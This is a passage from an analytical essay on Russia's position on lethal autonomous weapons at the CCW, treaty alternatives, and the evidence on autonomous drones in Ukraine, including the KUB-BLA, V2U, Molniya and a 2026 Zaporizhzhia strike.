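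Bendett returned to the prospects for regulation in a 2025 piece for the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, written with David Kirichenko, a research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society. They considered a comprehensive ban improbable, mainly because of the arms race they saw in Ukraine. Even if some states agreed to halt development, they wrote, China and Russia "certainly will not stop". They also argued that many military uses of autonomy rely on commercial technology, such as cheap microcomputers, which governments can hardly restrict. They concluded that the next best solution was for states to adopt unilateral constraints, informed by evolving international legal norms.

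The forecast about a ban was correct, but it was an easy one to make, because any CCW member could block a ban and Russia had opposed one since 2017. In November 2026, states would not even commit to negotiating a more modest protocol of prohibitions and restrictions, which could have left many autonomous weapons legal. If anything, Bendett and Kirichenko were not pessimistic enough about the diplomacy.

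A government can negotiate while it builds weapons, so the conference cannot show whether Russia and China have stopped developing them. China appears to be doing both. Creutz reports that it continues to develop autonomous weapons, reportedly in part with Russia, and that Jiutian, a large drone designed to launch swarms of smaller ones, made its first successful flight in December 2025. The flight shows continued investment, but not that the drones choose their own targets.

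China's diplomacy differs from Russia's. It abstained on the 2024 resolution and accepts the two-tier approach in principle, though this support may constrain it little. Kahn reported in 2021 that China backed a binding agreement but defined autonomous weapons too narrowly to cover much of the equipment it was developing. Bendett and Kirichenko therefore had good reason to pair China with Russia as a developer of weapons, but in Geneva the United States has been closer to Russia than China has. The United States is not stopping development either, and in January 2026 it adopted a strategy to secure American dominance in military AI.

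Their policy proposal has the advantage that a government can act on it without waiting for consensus. They expected democracies to have the strongest incentive, because democratic governments need public trust. They recognized but did not resolve the main difficulty, that one side may restrain its weapons while its enemy ignores the law. Unilateral constraints are likely to bind the armies that already take the law seriously, and any government can drop its own rules when they become inconvenient.

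Russia could accept the proposal with little change because it already insists that each state should choose its own controls. Bendett and Kirichenko want those controls to follow developing legal norms, but Russia denies that the law needs to develop. The proposal is therefore more useful as advice to Western governments and Ukraine than as a way to regulate Russia.

### A treaty outside the CCW

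Another way for supporters of a treaty to get around Russia's veto is to negotiate without Russia. Løvold wrote after the Review Conference that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to go elsewhere. Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that governments should be ready to consider a new process.

The treaties on anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions are precedents for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the formal UN process. Canada hosted the negotiations on mines, and Norway hosted those on cluster munitions. The United States joined neither treaty, yet many manufacturers stopped making land mines, and in 2014 the US government promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula, as Kahn recounts. Supporters infer that a treaty can create a norm that puts pressure even on countries that refuse to sign. Such a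 treaty could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, which Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said was outside the CCW's scope.

Pressure of this kind is weaker than a legal obligation, and a later government can withdraw a promise like the American one. Such pressure may also have less effect on Russia, which dismissed the cluster munitions treaty as politicized. Robert Trager, an international relations scholar who attended the 2021 conference, raised two further objections. The first is that countries are unlikely to give up LAWS alone if they fear an adversary will acquire them. The second is that governments understood the uses and limitations of mines and cluster munitions when they gave them up, but did not yet understand those of LAWS in 2021. The second objection has probably weakened as armies have gained experience with autonomy, but that experience could also make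 the weapons harder to give up.

The first objection applies to the Baltic states, Poland and Romania, which have abstained in General Assembly votes on LAWS. According to Creutz, they probably did so to keep their options open against Russia. If they joined a treaty without Russia, they would be bound by limits that their most likely enemy had rejected.

A narrower treaty might attract more of the major powers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed banning only small autonomous weapons designed mainly to target individuals. Tegmark argued that Russia and the United States should want to keep such weapons from terrorists and criminals. Putin raised a similar concern in 2020, when he warned about digital technologies reaching extremists. But Noel Sharkey, a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the proposal a fringe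 view and said that campaigners were just as worried about large autonomous aircraft.

West African states have also been pushing for a regional treaty banning LAWS, and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states have committed to seeking a treaty. Creutz warns that new forums may duplicate work and further alienate the most advanced military powers, but concludes that states should value them if the CCW fails. Russia's resistance to even informal consultations in New York suggests it does not consider such alternatives harmless.

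## Russian military writing and the use of drones in Ukraine

Russia tells other governments that people will keep control of autonomous weapons, with each state choosing the form of that control. Bendett's reading of Russian military literature gives some idea of how the army thinks about this control, and many of the writers he cites treat it as temporary.

### What Russian military authors expect

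In his 2023 paper for the Azure Forum, an Irish security think tank, Bendett reported that the Russian military establishment expects people to keep making the decisions for now. Ministry of Defense officials wrote that the final decision always belongs to the human commander, and that AI should give people better and faster information, not replace them. Other writers expect the human role to shrink until people mainly monitor the battlefield, analyze robotic systems' decisions and oversee the issuing of attack commands. Some Russian experts think their military intends to hand combat decisions to machines altogether. In 2020 the deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which funds high-risk military technology, said that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they could act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

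Some authors in the ministry doubt that machines can go that far, because developers train neural networks on examples limited to what experts know and official manuals contain, and a network may never find a solution outside those examples. A human commander can draw on a lifetime of experience and take an inventive risk under pressure. This is a good reason to keep people in command posts, but it matters much less for a drone that only has to recognize a truck or a fuel tank.

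In his 2024 report for CNAS, Bendett makes the same distinction between a near term with humans "firmly in the loop" and a long term in which technology replaces them. He told Fox News that year that Russian developers envisioned a slow evolution toward involving humans "as little as possible". He added that some of these statements predated the invasion of Ukraine, in which Russia has used a great deal of manpower. He also saw some preference for partial automation in Perimeter, a nuclear control system from the Cold War that still works and that he describes as semiautomatic. But a government may be far more careful with nuclear weapons than with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

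The ministry's official policy is its concept for weapons with AI, which it adopted on July 26, 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion. Bendett calls it one of the roadmaps guiding the military's adoption of AI, and Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. Bendett wrote that it enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI. These descriptions leave unclear whether a person must approve each attack.

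Russian authors have since become less informative. In *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, an interview with Jacobsen apparently from late 2025, Bendett said that a Russian article on military AI might spend three-quarters of its length summarizing Western sources. He had also heard nothing more about a military AI center that the ministry announced in 2022. Battlefield evidence therefore matters more than it did when he began this work.

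### The KUB-BLA dispute

The first dispute about Russian practice in Ukraine began in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion, when photographs on social media appeared to show the wreckage of a KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition that carries three kilograms of explosive. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) reported that the drone's maker, the Kalashnikov subsidiary ZALA Aero, advertised that it could detect objects and recognize their type in real time. WIRED cautioned that it was unclear whether Russia had let the drone choose its own targets.

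Bendett doubted that Russia would use an autonomous drone in Ukraine. Russian operations were chaotic, and if ground forces with all their means of gathering information could not make sense of what was happening, he asked, "then how could a drone?" This is a reason not to use such a weapon, but armies sometimes act unwisely, so it is weak evidence that Russia had not used one. Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned how these weapons were advertised. He said that when manufacturers promote autonomy, they often mean flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified.

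Gregory Allen, a former US defense official, made a stronger case later that year in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. He examined the two press releases behind the claim. One described ZALA's image recognition products for industry and agriculture and did not mention the KUB-BLA. The other said only that the operator enters the target's coordinates manually or the drone acquires them from its sensor image. That description matches the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators pick targets from a video feed and which a Russian executive had named as the KUB-BLA's equivalent. Kalashnikov was promoting the weapon heavily and would very likely have advertised a working AI targeting system. Allen and Bendett had collaborated on earlier research, so their agreement is not entirely independent, but anyone can check the press releases.

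Allen applied the US Defense Department's test for an autonomous weapon, which is whether it selects and engages targets by itself. By that test, a drone that only stays locked on a target someone else has chosen is not autonomous, and neither are the heat-seeking missiles that dozens of armies have used for decades. He also predicted that both sides would learn to jam the radio links that remotely piloted drones depend on, and that Russia would then want drones that needed those links less.

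### Target lock in 2025

In their February 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Bendett and Kirichenko wrote that many Russian drone projects used target lock, software that keeps a drone on a target after an operator has chosen it. The operator had the final say on what to attack, so a person was firmly in the loop for the decision to kill, "at least for now". They added that qualification because Russian companies regularly claimed to be developing drones that relied less on people for guidance and target selection. The companies had a clear incentive to do this. By an estimate quoted in the article, AI had raised the strike rate of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles, from between 30 and 50 percent to around 80 percent.

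At an event that May, recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bendett said that Russian drones with target lock "are not autonomous UAVs" because they still needed an operator to direct them and approve the target. He said that Russian "swarms" were usually groups of drones under human direction, almost always with at least one operator for each drone. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) likewise reported in June that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify a target.

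Target lock has since become a standard feature of some very cheap weapons. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) describes the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garages, and the state then paid to mass-produce it. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and every mass-produced version has a basic homing system. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

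### Is a drone with target lock a LAWS?

Suppose an operator flying such a drone sees a truck on the video feed and marks it on the screen. The software finds the truck again in each new camera image and steers toward it. When the drone is close to the truck, a jammer cuts the radio link. The drone flies on and hits the truck without further instruction.

Under the common definition this drone is not a LAWS, because a person selected the target. The Red Cross definition also excludes it, since it covers only weapons that select targets without human intervention, and a person chose the truck. That case is a little less simple because the definition counts tracking as part of selection, and the software did the tracking alone. Russia's definition excludes the drone both because an operator was involved and because an expendable drone probably counts as ordnance.

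Bondar explains that the Molniya's homing system does not recognize trucks or tanks, but follows a moving object that stands out from its background. If a truck passed close to a bus and the software picked up the bus instead, the drone would attack a target nobody had chosen. This would be a malfunction rather than autonomy by design, but the operator could no longer stop it. Russia lists timely intervention among its methods of human control, but with target lock the operator loses the ability to intervene as soon as the link fails. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable do not have this problem, because the operator can steer them until impact.

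### Drones with no operator link

The evidence that Russia has gone beyond target lock mainly concerns a drone called the V2U. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian specialists who took apart V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 found mobile network modems, which an operator could have used to communicate with the drone. Those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried an Nvidia minicomputer running a neural network that recognizes vehicles, infrastructure and human activity in camera images.

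The recognition software is a more important finding than the missing modem. Without a modem, nobody could have been steering the drone at the end of its flight, but it may have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. Bondar also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She treats this as a decision by the group of drones, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

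Bendett was more cautious in his interview with Jacobsen. He said that outsiders' knowledge of the V2U came mainly from Ukrainian sources and that Russia did not publicly acknowledge it. He added that most drones on both sides were still under human control and that neither side had yet shown fully autonomous swarms or widespread independent systems. AI-enabled drones had reportedly seen limited use, with people still overseeing decisions to engage. Even so, his position had changed since May, when he described Russian drones with AI as needing an operator's approval. By late 2025 he was saying that most drones were under human control and discussing a possible exception.

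A more serious case followed on July 6, 2026, when Russian drones struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators. They believe that an operator programs such a drone, a version of the Molniya, to fly to a place such as a gas station. The drone then picks its final target there by itself, for example a propane tank. The evidence was of several kinds:

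- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation.
- According to the experts, its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognize and attack.

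The code is better evidence than an advertisement or a flight pattern because it bears directly on how the drone selects targets. However, all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. There may have been earlier ones, since Bondar had written in April that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

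If the Ukrainian account is right, this drone meets the common definition of LAWS, because it searched a small area and selected an object to attack, but probably not Russia's, because it is expendable. Russia's definition would also exclude the armed version of the V2U, which destroys itself, but could include a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute, even though it carries no warhead.

Ukraine has also been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, is the source of a June 2026 report that ten drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar and killed some of them. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024, and Ukraine has not confirmed it. Mako discusses the claim in *Fully Autonomous Drones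 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

### What the war says about Russia's diplomacy

In the same article, Mako agrees with analysts who think Russia resists binding rules to keep its military options open. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, which would mean the tests were under way while Russia negotiated over the GGE's report and the Review Conference. The tests make Mako's view more plausible than it was in 2017, because a treaty could now restrict weapons the Russian army is trying out.

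Still, a government's weapons do not determine its diplomacy. Ukraine is testing similar drones and has supported UN resolutions that emphasize the human role in the use of force. Bendett's work only partly supports the explanation that Russia opposes a treaty to protect particular weapons. He documents a long-standing Russian ambition to rely less on people, and he and Kirichenko wrote that Russia would not stop developing autonomous weapons, but neither point is a claim that Russia has this motive.

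In an April 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Mako responds to Russia's claim that autonomy can improve compliance with IHL, arguing that Russian drones have reduced compliance in Ukraine. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and that casualties rose 120 percent from 2024. He does not separate the figures for Russian and Ukrainian drones, or for drones with and without AI. He also cites UN and Human Rights Watch investigations that describe widespread and systematic Russian attacks on civilians, some of them deliberate.

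The attacks in Kherson are the best-known example. Residents speak of a "human safari" in which Russian drone pilots hunt people in the streets, and some suspect the pilots are practicing. Bendett and Kirichenko suggested that Russia might also be using the attacks to train AI models, but offered no evidence beyond the gradual arrival of autonomous drones.

Deliberate attacks by human pilots are evidence about Russia's respect for the law, not about autonomy. Mako observes that a human commander still makes the final decision to engage, and that Russian forces have also attacked civilians with fiber-optic drones, which give the operator complete control. His figures therefore cannot show that autonomy made compliance with the law worse. The number of drones also grew enormously during the war, which could account for much of the increase in casualties. Mako does establish that human control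 does not protect civilians when the person in control intends to kill them. This damages Russia's case, which depends on trusting its commanders and its own weapon reviews. It is also awkward for campaigners who regard human control as the main safeguard.

Bendett's comments bear more directly on Russia's technical claim. He told Jacobsen that AI-enabled systems do not always adapt quickly to even minor changes on the battlefield, and that an AI could make the wrong choice where civilians and combatants are hard to tell apart. If so, a drone that never tires may still be worse than a person at distinguishing between them. Bendett was judging the technology in general, not comparing the results of Russian attacks with and without autonomy.

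The war may also have barely tested Russia's promise of human control, because people still control most of its weapons. The most direct support for this view comes from Bendett, who said repeatedly in 2025 that operators approved the targets, and who discounted Russian talk of swarms and AI as exaggerated. Russia's launches of millions of drones under human control are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with weapons that need no operator.

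The strike in Zaporizhzhia may have been such a test. If a person must approve each target, as "human in the loop" usually implies, Russia failed the test. But Russia could answer that it kept its promise. Someone chose the gas station and sent the drone there, and the software limited what it would attack. In its papers, Russia counts such limits as human control. On that reading, the promise excludes very little, because almost any weapon that a commander deliberately launches is under human control.
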